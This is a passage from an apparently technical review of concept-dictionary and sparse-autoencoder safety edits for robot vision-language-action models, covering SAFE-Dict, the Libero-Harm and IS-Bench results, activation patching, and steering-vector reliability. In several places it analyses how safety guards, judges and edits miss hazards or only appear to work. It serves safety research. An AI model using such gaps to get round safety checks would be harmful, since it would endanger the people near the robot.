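When the robot runs, SAFE-Dict looks for concept strengths z that approximately rebuild the activation h from the dictionary. It minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + α × Σ|zᵢ| + β × Σzᵢ²

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second pushes most strengths to zero, and the third makes the result more stable where directions overlap. An SAE works similarly, but here every column of D has a name from the start.

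Each concept also has a harm weight w between 0 and 1, which the language model assigns when it writes the sentences. Its instructions give reference values such as 0.02 for a paper towel, 0.30 for a fork and 0.85 for a bottle of bleach. The score is

s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|, summed over the harmful concepts

If s is above 0.85, SAFE-Dict takes the harmful concepts that contribute most to it, eight by default, and weakens each by 60%:

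zᵢ′ = 0.4 × zᵢ

It then adds only the change to the original activation, h′ = h + D(z′ − z). This matters because 128 directions can describe only a small part of an activation with thousands of numbers. (The main text of the paper gives a simpler formula, h′ = Dz′, which would discard the rest, probably including much of what the robot needs in order to move. The detailed algorithm in the appendix keeps it.)

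Suppose the instruction is to put a gasoline can on the stove. Gasoline has a weight of 0.9 and a strength of 0.8, and the stove has 0.5 for both. The score is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.72 + 0.25 = 0.97

This is above the threshold, so the strengths fall to 0.32 and 0.20, and the score falls to 0.39. An activation that scored 0.84 would have kept its full score. A slightly less dangerous request can therefore leave more than twice as much of the dangerous concepts in the model. The observer-based edit of Buurmeijer and colleagues would instead weaken both concepts by about 12%, just enough to bring the score down to the threshold.

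Now suppose gasoline appears alone, at a strength of 1.0. The score is 0.90, and the edit switches on again. But the task might be to move the can away from a heater, and the edit could then stop the robot from removing a hazard. One of the sentences Wen and colleagues show for gasoline is a request of this kind.

A weighted sum can also miss a danger that comes from a combination. If "metal mug" had a weight of 0.3 and "microwave" a weight of 0.4, a request that fully activated both concepts would score only 0.7, which might be too low to stop the robot from putting the mug in the microwave. Handing a knife to a child and taking one away from a child would get the same score if both requests activated "knife" and "child" equally.

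*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem by pairing each dangerous task with a safe one that needs the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a stove or on a tray. The paper also tests a separate vision-language model as a judge that can stop the robot. The judge caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the hazards to property, which include throwing away a wallet or a ring. A list of harmful objects would have the same gap, because neither a wallet nor a bin is dangerous.

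Detecting danger separately from weakening concepts might help. SAFE-Dict uses the same concept strengths for both, so if it underestimates a concept, it may both fail to detect the danger and weaken the concept too little. *Detect and Suppress* (2026), which defends robot models against adversarial images, weakens one SAE feature only when a separate classifier detects an attack. A classifier for household hazards could learn from whole situations.

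### Harmful tasks with a robot arm

Wen and colleagues built a test set, Libero-Harm, by making minimal changes to ordinary simulated tabletop tasks, mainly to the wording. One instruction is to put a gasoline-filled can on the stove, and another is to put a metal mug in the microwave. On OpenVLA, SAFE-Dict reduced success on the harmful tasks from 84.7% to 7.8%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 78.6% to 75.8%. Adding a safety prompt before the instruction reduced success on the harmful tasks to 41.2%. SAFE-Dict also reduced harmful behaviour on two sets of adversarial instructions, though on one of them it was barely better than an existing defence.

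These effects are large, but it is unclear why weakening "gasoline" should stop the robot. The edit adds no instruction to refuse. Removing the concept from the request would leave a request to put a can on the stove, which the robot can do. The robot might even ignore the change in wording, since *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that robot models often repeat the original task when the instruction changes.

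The edit may instead work by making the robot fail at the task. Gasoline is the danger, but the robot also has to find the gasoline can and reach the stove, so weakening the concepts of gasoline and stove could leave the arm without a target. That would still prevent the fire, but it would be less reliably safe, because a robot that fumbles with a can of gasoline may drop it.

Completion rates don't distinguish a robot that never attempts a dangerous task from one that fails at the last moment. Chen and colleagues therefore also record whether the robot reaches a point where the harm is nearly irreversible. After fine-tuning on safe tasks only, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached that point in 61%. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that harmful intent is harder to read from a model's activations after robot training. They also found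 that one of their two robot models looked safe only because added words made it fail. The safety prompt may have confused OpenVLA in the same way.

The small loss on ordinary tasks does not rule out general disruption either. If those tasks rarely pass the threshold, the edit is rarely active, so the robot's success on them is little evidence of how it behaves when the edit is on. A harmless task with a dangerous object is the informative test, because the edit does switch on there.

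Wen and colleagues varied the harm weights but kept the dictionary and all other settings the same. This gives some idea of how much the choice of concepts matters.

| Harm weights | Success on harmful tasks (Libero-Harm) | Total success (IS-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| From the language model | 7.8% | 59.2% |
| Equal for all harmful concepts | 9.6% | 57.8% |
| Shuffled among the harmful concepts | 13.1% | 54.9% |
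| Equal for all concepts, including harmless ones | 8.4% | 52.1% |

Shuffling the weights kept about 93% of the reduction in success on harmful tasks, and treating a bowl as being as dangerous as gasoline kept 99%. The correct weights make the edit more selective, which mainly helped the robot complete other tasks. An unselective edit also stops nearly all the harmful tasks, so a random-direction control with the same trigger is especially important. Wen and colleagues used random directions to check which examples a concept retrieves, but not how the robot behaves.

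### Weakening one concept at a time

An experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing a single concept. The trigger is the same, but when it fires, SAFE-Dict weakens only the concept being tested. The figures are drops from the unedited model, apparently in percentage points.

| Concept weakened | Drop in harmful success on related tasks | Drop in success on matched harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
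| Gasoline | 63.5 | 1.7 |
| Bleach bottle | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| Knife | 56.8 | 1.4 |
| Scissors | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| Average of the four | 57.2 | 1.4 |

A single concept therefore accounts for much of the effect, which supports the claim that the directions matter. The support would be stronger if weakening "scissors" had little effect on the gasoline tasks, but the table shows only matching pairs of concepts and tasks.

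The harmless tasks resemble the harmful ones in structure, but the dangerous object is either absent or not a safety risk. Results for these two cases should be reported separately. When there is no dangerous object, the trigger should stay off, so the success rate can hardly change. When the robot has to put a knife in a drawer, the edit may well be active, and the result would show whether the robot can still handle knives. A drop of 1.4 points across both groups could hide a large loss in the second.

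*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (2026) includes a test of this kind for models that answer in text, counting how often they refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Its concept edit caused few extra refusals, far fewer than a safety prompt did. A similar test for a robot would use instructions to store, clean or remove dangerous objects. Chen and colleagues' pairs would also work, because the robot has to complete the safe task in each pair and not carry out the dangerous one.

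Retraining is a strong baseline. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on safe tasks mixed with examples in which the robot turns back from a dangerous one. On a real arm, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed at about 47%. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that look and sound alike, such as those that involve handing something to a baby. SAFE-Dict avoids retraining, but the evidence for it comes only from simulation, as the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) notes.

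### Safety over several steps

Unlike the dangerous tasks in Libero-Harm, those in Lu, Chen and colleagues' *IS-Bench* (2025) are harmless in themselves, but the robot has to take precautions while doing them. The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks. A vision-language model chooses the next step from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cabinet or putting one object on another, so the benchmark tests planning rather than motor control.

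Some precautions come before the risky step, such as wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it, and others come after, such as turning off the stove after cooking. Total success counts all the tasks the robot completes, while safe success counts only those in which it also meets every safety condition that applies.

The table compares results for Qwen2.5-VL. It has two columns for the safety prompt because the figures Wen and colleagues report differ from those in the original benchmark paper.

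| Measure | No defence | Safety prompt, as Wen and colleagues print it | Safety prompt, from Lu and colleagues | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total success | 66.5% | 29.8% | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Safe success | 27.3% | 67.9% | 29.8% | 72.5% |
| Safety conditions met | 42.0% | 52.7% | 67.9% | 57.8% |
| Conditions before a risky step | 19.4% | 73.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Conditions after a risky step | 53.2% | 42.7% | 73.3% | 52.0% |

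The printed figures for the safety prompt put safe success above total success, which is impossible because every safe success is also a success. They are Lu and colleagues' figures moved up by one row. Wen and colleagues conclude from them that prompting sharply reduces total success. Prompting does reduce it, but to 49.1%, not 29.8%. The runs in the "no defence" column weren't entirely undefended, since they included a general reminder to consider hazards.

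SAFE-Dict's figures have the same contradiction, with 72.5% safe success and 59.2% total success. They may also be shifted by one row, in which case safe success would be 59.2% and the figure for total success would be missing. Nothing in the paper confirms this, and even 59.2% would be surprisingly high, because the same model completed only 45.3% of the tasks safely when Lu and colleagues told it exactly which safety conditions to meet. The best model in their study, GPT-4o, reached 67.5% with the same help. Until someone corrects the table, it can't show how much SAFE-Dict helps on IS-Bench.

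The method may also suit this benchmark poorly, because Lu and colleagues found that the models' main weakness was failing to notice risks. A robot that has to turn off the stove later needs to keep track of it, and weakening "stove" seems more likely to make the robot miss that step. In the printed figures, SAFE-Dict does no better than the undefended model on conditions that come after a risky step. But it does far better on conditions that come before one, which this explanation doesn't predict.

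### Using a dictionary on another benchmark

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary works outside the benchmark that supplied its concepts. They used Qwen2.5-VL for this, so the test doesn't show whether the OpenVLA result transfers.

Without a defence, success on the harmful tasks of Libero-Harm was 73.4%. A dictionary built on Libero-Harm reduced it to 10.9%, and one built on IS-Bench reduced it to 27.6%. The share of the improvement that survived the move is

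(73.4 − 27.6) / (73.4 − 10.9) = 45.8 / 62.5 ≈ 73%

This test is more demanding than most of those on robot and driving models because both the instructions and the scenes come from another collection. Most of the effect remained, which is encouraging. For safety, though, the number of harmful tasks that still succeed matters more than the share of the effect that was kept, and about two and a half times as many succeeded with the borrowed dictionary.

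Two different explanations would fit these figures. The borrowed dictionary may lack a useful direction for some hazards and work perfectly on the others. In that case, it would miss about 27% of the tasks, since

0.27 × 73.4 + 0.73 × 10.9 ≈ 27.6

The concept set may lack some concepts that the new scenes require, or it may contain them all but with directions that fit those scenes less well. A developer could fix the first problem by adding concepts, while the second would require new sentences or images for the existing concepts. Reporting results separately for hazards that appear in both benchmarks would show which explanation is right.

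The two benchmarks also both involve household tasks, fire hazards and contaminated food, so many of their concepts probably overlap. A dictionary built from kitchen tasks might do much worse in a workshop. All the tests also used the same model.

In the other direction, a dictionary built on Libero-Harm raised safe success on IS-Bench from 27.3% to 63.4%, compared with 72.5% for one built on IS-Bench:

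(63.4 − 27.3) / (72.5 − 27.3) = 36.1 / 45.2 ≈ 80%

This figure deserves much less confidence. Total success with the borrowed dictionary was 56.8%, which is lower than safe success, so both dictionaries' results contain the same contradiction. If the rows are misaligned, the 80% is the share of safety conditions the robot met, not the share of tasks it completed safely.

An easier test changed the phrasing of the sentences but kept the same benchmarks. Dictionaries built from two sets of phrasings gave nearly equal harmful success rates, 8.1% and 8.7%. The ordinary success rates, about 75%, are labeled as IS-Bench results, but even the undefended model reaches only 66.5% on that benchmark. They are close to OpenVLA's success rate on ordinary tabletop tasks, so the labels may be wrong here as well.

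### What the theory assumes

Wen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why the method should work on new inputs. Its first part concerns the directions. It assumes that an activation is a sum of a few concept directions plus noise, and that the sentences for a concept activate that concept and suppress the others. If the concept also stands out clearly from the noise, the angle between the estimated and the true direction shrinks with the number of sentences n:

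sin(angle) ≤ constant × √(log d / n)

where d is the length of the activation. With 40 sentences and 4,096 numbers, the square root is about 0.46. If the constant were 1, which the argument doesn't establish, the estimate could be off by up to 27°.

The assumption about the sentences is doubtful. The language model is instructed to include realistic objects alongside the concept, so gasoline will often appear with garages and generators. One of the sentences for "bowl" mentions a child's high chair, although "child" is a separate concept in the dictionary. The toy planner had the same problem when its pedestrian direction picked up slow traffic. A direction labelled "stove" could depend partly on where the stove usually stands.

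The second part concerns the decision to intervene. It assumes that the right decision depends only on which concepts are present and how strongly, that small changes in the strengths change the decision only slightly, and that the errors in the estimated strengths are small on average. The bound is then

error on new inputs ≤ ideal error + L × ε + a term that grows with √(M / n)

Here ε is the average error in the strengths, L is how sensitive the decision is to them, M is the number of concepts, and n is now the total number of samples.

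The example of the knife and the child shows the problem with the first assumption. A dictionary that contains only objects leaves out who is giving what to whom, and more data cannot fix this. Wen and colleagues describe many of the Libero-Harm hazards as harmless objects that become dangerous in combination. Their dictionary can include some combinations as single concepts, such as "lit stove", but someone has to think of each one. The second assumption also fits poorly with a threshold rule, because a yes-or-no decision changes abruptly at 0.85.

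Even if all the assumptions held, the bound would cover only whether SAFE-Dict intervenes when it should. It wouldn't cover what the robot does after the edit, which the experiments leave most uncertain.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss hazards that aren't in the dictionary, and that it doesn't address perception errors or unstable movements. They suggest adding concepts over time, but expanding the dictionary from 32 to 256 concepts modestly reduced total success on IS-Bench, from 62.8% to 58.3%. Adding concepts would also help only with hazards that someone has recognised. If no concept in the dictionary describes the danger of heating a sealed jar, a robot could cause an explosion by doing so, and its harm score might be the same as when it warms soup.

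## Whether robot features stand for concepts or remembered movements

SAFE-Dict weakens directions labelled "gasoline" or "stove", and a developer relies on those labels to know what the robot will stop doing. But those directions may partly encode where an object usually is, because most objects stay in roughly the same place across a robot's demonstrations. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether robot models act on the objects they see or repeat remembered movements. They studied five VLA models and one robot model that takes no instructions in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated.

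### An object and its usual place

Suppose that in every demonstration with a cup, the cup stands at the front left of the table and the robot reaches for it there. A feature's strength might be

f = a × (a cup is visible) + b × (the target is at the front left)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. In the demonstrations the two brackets are always equal, so the data reveal only the sum a + b. A feature with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 looks exactly like one with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and an engineer would label both "cup". If someone moves the cup to the right, the first feature drops to 0.9 and the second to 0.1.

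Raising the second feature would send the arm to the front left even if the cup were elsewhere. If a "knife" feature had the same fault, removing it might stop the robot from reaching for where knives lay in the demonstrations, but not from picking up a knife elsewhere. Tests with the usual layout would not reveal this fault. The speed edits of Häon and colleagues are less likely to have this problem, since a robot can move slowly anywhere on the table.

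Robot models depend on the positions of objects. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects in simulated tasks, where π0.5's success rate falls from at least 92% to between 8% and 38%. In their own runs of one task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups.

### Inserting one task into another

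The main test extends activation patching to a whole run. The researchers store the model's activations at every step while it carries out task A. They then place the robot in scene B, tell it to do task B, and overwrite its activations step by step with those from task A. They reason that the robot should find the object in scene B if the activations represent a task such as "pick up the target", but should repeat its path from task A if the activations represent a path through space.

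In π0.5, a backbone called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, computes the next 50 movements. Grant and colleagues overwrite the last two of the expert's 18 layers at all 50 positions. They score the result by comparing directions of movement:

Δ = cos(movement, A's movement) − cos(movement, B's movement)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A step counts as following A if Δ is above 0.05 and as following B if it is below −0.05. Steps in between are ties, which the main measure leaves out. The middle column below covers every step, including ties, and is based only on whether Δ is above zero.

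| Model | Followed A, without ties | Followed A, all steps | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots | 57.0% | no figure | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA, a small model | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The π0.5 result of 99.6% covers 1,968 episodes. The paper presents it as a share of episodes, but its formula counts steps. Ties, where the movement resembled neither task clearly more than the other, make up 0.3% of π0.5's steps and 60% of X-VLA's. For GR00T, a version of the measure that uses gripper velocity and includes ties gives only 6.7%.

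SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments. Overwriting its action expert made it follow A in 78.6% of runs, and overwriting the part that handles images and text did so in 25.6%. The 78.6% figure is the fairer comparison with π0.5.

It is also easy to score high on this measure. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps of task A, π0.5 still scored 87%, although a shuffled recording cannot take the arm along A's path in the right order. They also compared the shapes of whole paths in 338 unshuffled runs, and 87% of these paths were closer to A's than to B's.

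### Why the robot could hardly have done otherwise

The edit overwrites the last two layers before the output, replacing what the expert has computed about scene B with what it computed about scene A. The robot therefore receives commands for scene A and has almost no way to respond to scene B.

An appendix to the paper confirms this. π0.5 starts each set of movements as random noise and refines it in ten rounds. When Grant and colleagues reuse the noise from task A along with the activations, the output matches A's original command exactly, so the test in effect replays that command. A model with a perfect concept of a cup would also repeat A's path under these conditions, so the 99.6% is weak evidence about what the activations represent.

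The random-direction control doesn't settle whether the features stand for concepts or remembered movements. Random activations of the same size made π0.5 follow A about half the time, which is chance when every step is counted as either A or B. This rules out any strong disturbance being enough to trigger A's movement, but a recording would do better than random activations whether or not the model understood the task.

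Inserting the recording at partial strength is more informative because the rest of the activation still responds to scene B. With an equal blend, 34 of 35 runs followed A, so the recording outweighed the model's own corrections. With a quarter of A's activation, only 4 runs followed A, but the number that succeeded on task B still fell from 34 to 19.

Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on a tenth of the data and found that it still followed A in all 54 runs. They conclude that the effect does not depend on the number of demonstrations. But because both layers were fully overwritten, one would expect this result whatever the model had learned.

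### A moved object on a real arm

The researchers repeated the test on a UR10e robot arm, with π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. They recorded the model's activations while the arm put a plush toy in a bowl, then inserted them when the instruction was to stack blocks. They also did the reverse. The arm stacked the blocks in all 26 runs with the block-stacking activations. With the toy activations, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs, and it often failed to grasp the soft toy. With random activations, the arm carried out the recorded task in 1 of 48 runs.

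They then moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper and released there. It grasped empty air or whichever block was in the way. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Given the instruction for the recorded task but no inserted activations, π0.5 reached for the object in its new position. This means it used its cameras to find the object, so Grant and colleagues attribute the fixed position to the inserted activations.

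Adding a "cup" direction changes the activation much less than replacing all of it. The rest of the activation stays in place, including camera information about the cup's position, so the arm may still find a cup that has moved. But if the direction mostly encodes location, the arm may go to the old spot. Replacing the whole activation can't show which would happen. To find out, an engineer would have to add only the "cup" direction, move the cup, and watch where the arm goes.

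### Damage before any edit

Inserting an unedited SAE lowered the GTRS planner's score only slightly, but it can make a robot fail nearly all its tasks. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's expert activations with unedited SAE reconstructions. Success fell from 89.9% to 81.3% when the SAE processed the 50 movement positions separately. When it processed their average and copied the result to every position, success fell to 3.3%, although R² stayed above 0.95.

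R² can be high even when this collapse occurs. Suppose an activation value varies between −10 and 10 from scene to scene, but by only 0.2 between the positions for approaching and grasping. Averaging preserves nearly all the variation but erases the small difference that determines when the gripper closes. If the researchers computed R² against the average instead of the 50 original activations, it would not reflect this loss at all.

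| Model | No SAE | SAE on each position | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The high figures for X-VLA and GR00T in the last column are doubtful. The paper labels them as results of replacing the activation, but its introduction says these two models still work with averaging only if the SAE's output is added to the original activation. An appendix reports only 3.3% for X-VLA and 2.0% for GR00T with replacement, in the one setting tested for each.

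Models that output discrete commands are more easily damaged by inserting an SAE. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) inserted SAEs into the original OpenVLA, which selects each command from 256 fixed values. At layer 16 the SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. At the best layer it was 34.8%. A small error can change which value the model selects. The robot often stalls, because when it barely moves it keeps receiving the same image. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tested. Both groups avoid this damage in their feature edits by adding only the change to the model's activations, as SAFE-Dict does.

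An SAE trained on one robot may not work on another either. One that Grant and colleagues trained on X-VLA's LIBERO activations reconstructed new LIBERO activations with an R² of 0.99 at the first layer, but activations from a simulated WidowX arm with an R² of only 0.34. By the middle of the network, it did no better on the WidowX arm than guessing the mean. The concept dictionary of Wen and colleagues kept most of its effect on another benchmark, but that test did not involve a new robot.

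### Removing single features

Grant and colleagues also looked for features that match named concepts, such as "open" or "bowl". They favoured features that were often active and whose activity differed strongly between tasks with and without the concept. On a set of ten tasks, the best feature for each concept they examined identified the right tasks every time.

This result is weaker evidence that the features stand for concepts than it seems, because "interact" applied to only one of the ten tasks and "open" to two. A feature that recognised a particular table layout would have scored just as well for "interact".

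Removing a single feature had no effect on success in 54% of the concept–task pairs for π0.5 and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers suggest this is because several features represent each concept. But in most layers of π0.5's expert, at least 40% of the removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. Neither result does much to help an engineer make the robot avoid one object while it keeps working.

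In one direct comparison on π0.5, removing features chosen for their concepts left success at 93%, while removing features that track the arm's movements lowered success by 14 points. This suggests that the expert relies more on the movement features, though redundancy could also explain why the concept features seemed dispensable.

Stronger edits mostly harmed performance. Multiplying features by −3 lowered π0.5's success by 84 points but OpenVLA-OFT's by only 6. These figures measure task completion, so they don't show whether the robot's behaviour changed in the way the feature's name suggests.

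### Features that recur across tasks

A feature that belongs to one demonstration is a poor basis for an edit meant to work elsewhere. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, therefore sort features into "general" ones, which respond to the same kind of event in many demonstrations, and "memorized" ones, which respond to a particular episode or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest. These are the results for one layer of each model:

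| Model and training data | Tasks in the analysed data | General features | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 10 | 8 of 1,775 | 99.5% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 40 | 32 of 2,044 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (real robot recordings) | 1,545 | 104 of 2,046 | 94.9% |

More varied training data goes with more general features, although the models and robots differ too. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the classifier. For LIBERO, its score is approximately

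−4.20 + 1.89 × (bursts of activity per episode) + 1.80 × (share of episodes)

with smaller terms for the strength and length of the activity. The first average covers only episodes in which the feature is active. A feature that becomes active once in every episode scores −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51, which corresponds to a 38% probability of being general. Unless its activity is unusually strong, the classifier calls it memorized even though it appears everywhere.

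Swann and colleagues describe a DROID feature that responds to grasping a lid, whether it is metal, glass, paper or plastic. The feature was active in 116 of 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, but the classifier counted it as memorized because few episodes involve lids and it stays active throughout them. A "knife" feature would probably show the same pattern. The classifier may therefore count some of the features that matter most for safety as memorized, and the shares in the last column are likely too high.

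Most of the general features the researchers highlight correspond to phases of movement. One is active when the gripper is above an object, just before the grasp. When they added the feature's direction in three simulated tasks, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Another feature is active while the robot carries something. Adding that direction in three tasks made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

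In the second result, the same vector sent the arm to a plate in one task and a basket in another, which is evidence that the feature is not tied only to a location. But each destination was in its usual place, so the model could have combined "go to the destination" with a remembered position for that task. Moving the basket would test this. Swann and colleagues do not give success rates for these runs, and they warn that many features with a clear activation pattern have weak or unpredictable effects. According to Grant and colleagues, the work also includes tests on a real robot, in which features steer the choice of object when the instruction is empty. Those tests would be especially informative if the objects also swapped places.

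Swann and colleagues say on their project page that a feature isn't guaranteed to correspond to a single human concept. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses their statistics to subdivide general features into those that describe the current situation and those that predict what comes next. This makes the labels more precise about time but doesn't separate an object from its location.

### Features tied to events

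Jin and colleagues start from the robot's movement, finding turning points in the gripper's path and grouping similar ones using the camera images, the robot's state and the time within the task. One group might contain all the moments when the robot releases a bowl. They then rank features by how sharply each feature's activity changes at such moments, and suppress the highest-ranked features to see whether the robot still completes the task.

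On OpenVLA, suppressing single features chosen this way measurably reduced success, and more so than suppressing features chosen by average activity or at random. Editing single features in π0.5's backbone had barely any effect, but its action expert collapsed under nearly any activity-based selection of features.

This method is even more tied to movement than Swann and colleagues' method. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a switch to another object if the gripper's path stayed the same. It can find a feature for "releasing", but it cannot distinguish "releasing the cup" from "opening the gripper at the front left".

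The two groups seem to disagree about π0.5's backbone, where Swann and colleagues stopped the robot from grasping with one direction and Jin and colleagues found almost no response. Their edits differ, however. Jin and colleagues multiply a feature's current strength z by α, which changes the activation by

(α − 1) × z × d

where d is the feature's direction. If the feature is inactive, z is zero and nothing changes. If it is active, about 63 others are active alongside it and may make up for its loss. Swann and colleagues add αd at every position, whatever the feature is doing, so they can impose a strong signal that the model would not have produced. A feature can therefore be a good handle for steering without being necessary for the task.

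Swann and colleagues average all image and text positions before training their SAEs, a practice Grant and colleagues warn about. At the backbone layer from which both of Swann and colleagues' steering directions come, writing an averaged reconstruction back into π0.5 reduced success to zero. Their steering avoids this damage because they take only a direction from the SAE and never write the reconstruction back. The averaged features may still miss details such as which word or part of the image matters.

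### Supplying a goal without an instruction

Grant and colleagues' best evidence for a usable direction also comes from adding one to the backbone. In ten tasks that share one scene, they replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then added a direction computed from the difference between the backbone's activations with the true instruction and with the filler.

| Input to π0.5 | Chosen task completed, of 150 runs |
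|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler only | 12 |
| Filler and the task's direction | 113 |
| Filler and a random direction | 6 |
| Filler and another task's direction | 2 |

The random direction and the other task's direction had the same strength, so the effect depends on which direction the researchers add. At a slightly later layer, a version built from 32 SAE features completed 64 runs, and the full direction completed 74. A group of features can evidently represent a goal even where removing one of them has little effect.

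The method works better on some models than on others. On SmolVLA, it required a different vector for each word position, and a single averaged direction failed in all 150 runs. The edits tried on OpenVLA-OFT had no effect. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the direction could override a competing instruction, as a developer would need it to if a user asked for something dangerous.

Each direction came from runs in the same scene where it was tested, so the direction for "put the bowl on the plate" might represent the bowl, the whole task, or a path to the bowl's usual place. Swapping the positions of the bowl and another object before adding the direction would show whether the robot follows the bowl or goes to its old position.

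## What larger tests on language models show about transfer

Grant and colleagues tested their task directions on ten tasks in a single scene. Tests on language models cover dozens of concepts, often with hundreds of inputs each. These tests are relevant to robots because VLA models usually start as models of images and text, and because engineers build many of the edits the same way in both kinds of model.

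These tests are more useful for learning how to build and check an edit than for predicting how a robot will move under one. A language model outputs words, and most of these tests end once it has chosen between two answers, so an edit's effects can't build up as they can in a closed loop. Some robot models also compute their movements in a separate network, such as π0.5's action expert, that never produced text.

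### How many inputs move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets are about a single trait or belief. The set on short-sightedness, for example, includes a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. For each set, they built a difference-in-means vector from some of the questions and tested it on others.

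They measure the model's leaning on a question as

m = score of the answer that shows the trait − score of the other answer

They then add the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fit a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. If m is −2 at a strength of −1, 0 without the edit and 2 at a strength of 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the edit pushes the model towards the opposite of the intended answer.

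Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which hide such reversals. For questions about accepting a new, equally harmless goal, the slopes cluster around a high value. For questions about short-sightedness, they form two separate clusters, and in several sets almost half the questions have a negative slope. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of reversals on 36 of these sets with the same Llama model, ranging from 3% for the most reliable concept to 50% for the least reliable.

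We would expect a share of 50% from a vector with no consistent effect, so the worst concepts do no better than chance. However, a reversal doesn't always change the answer, because m can fall slightly while the same answer stays ahead.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the layout of the questions. Some vectors work better when the intended answer is option A, and others when it is B. Suppose a vector raises m by 0.5 through the concept itself, and also favours option B by 0.8. Then m rises by 1.3 when the intended answer is B and falls by 0.3 when it is A. With equal numbers of each, the average is still +0.5, even though the edit lowers m on half the questions. This bias appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer positions when they built the vectors. Similarly, a "pedestrian" edit could make a car brake for people on the left and speed up for people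 on the right, even if the data contained equal numbers of both.

### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues also built steering vectors with a standard prompt and applied them to questions that included an extra instruction encouraging or discouraging the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In other tests, either the general instructions or the user's message encouraged the trait while the other discouraged it.

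Concepts that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so, with a rank correlation between the two conditions of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the concepts, so it would be perfect even if every vector lost half its strength. On average the vectors weakened, especially on Qwen, and a few concepts transferred badly.

Steering vectors tended to transfer better between two prompts when the unedited model behaved similarly under both. The correlation was weak, but it is a concern for safety because an engineer would build a braking edit partly from scenes in which the planner brakes, and would need the edit most when the planner doesn't brake.

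Two ratios are useful for measuring how much of an effect survives transfer. Tan and colleagues divide the old vector's slope under the new prompt by the slope of a vector built for that prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) divides the effect in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by the effect in English, measuring each against the unedited model in the same language. Suppose a vector built in one city raises a braking score by 0.6 there and by 0.3 in a second city, where a newly built vector also raises it by 0.3. The first ratio is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the edit has lost half its effect in the second city, and rebuilding the vector there would not help.

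In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the test setting mattered more than the origin of the vector. The paper's vectors increase how often a model's written reasoning acknowledges a cue in the prompt. On Gemma-3 12B, vectors built from any of the datasets worked on one set of questions, even when they had no effect on the questions they were built from. A vector that fails in its original setting may therefore still work elsewhere, and success in one test setting may be weak evidence of how a vector will perform where the robot will work.

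Concepts that are steerable in one model also tend to be steerable in another. Tan and colleagues built separate vectors for Llama and Qwen and found a rank correlation of 0.769 between how steerable the concepts were in each model. A team could therefore use a small model to choose promising concepts before building the edit on a larger one.

### Seven ways to build the same vector

Some concepts may be hard to steer because the prompts used to build their vectors are poor. To test this, Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt types, each with a different combination of one or more of three parts: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples.

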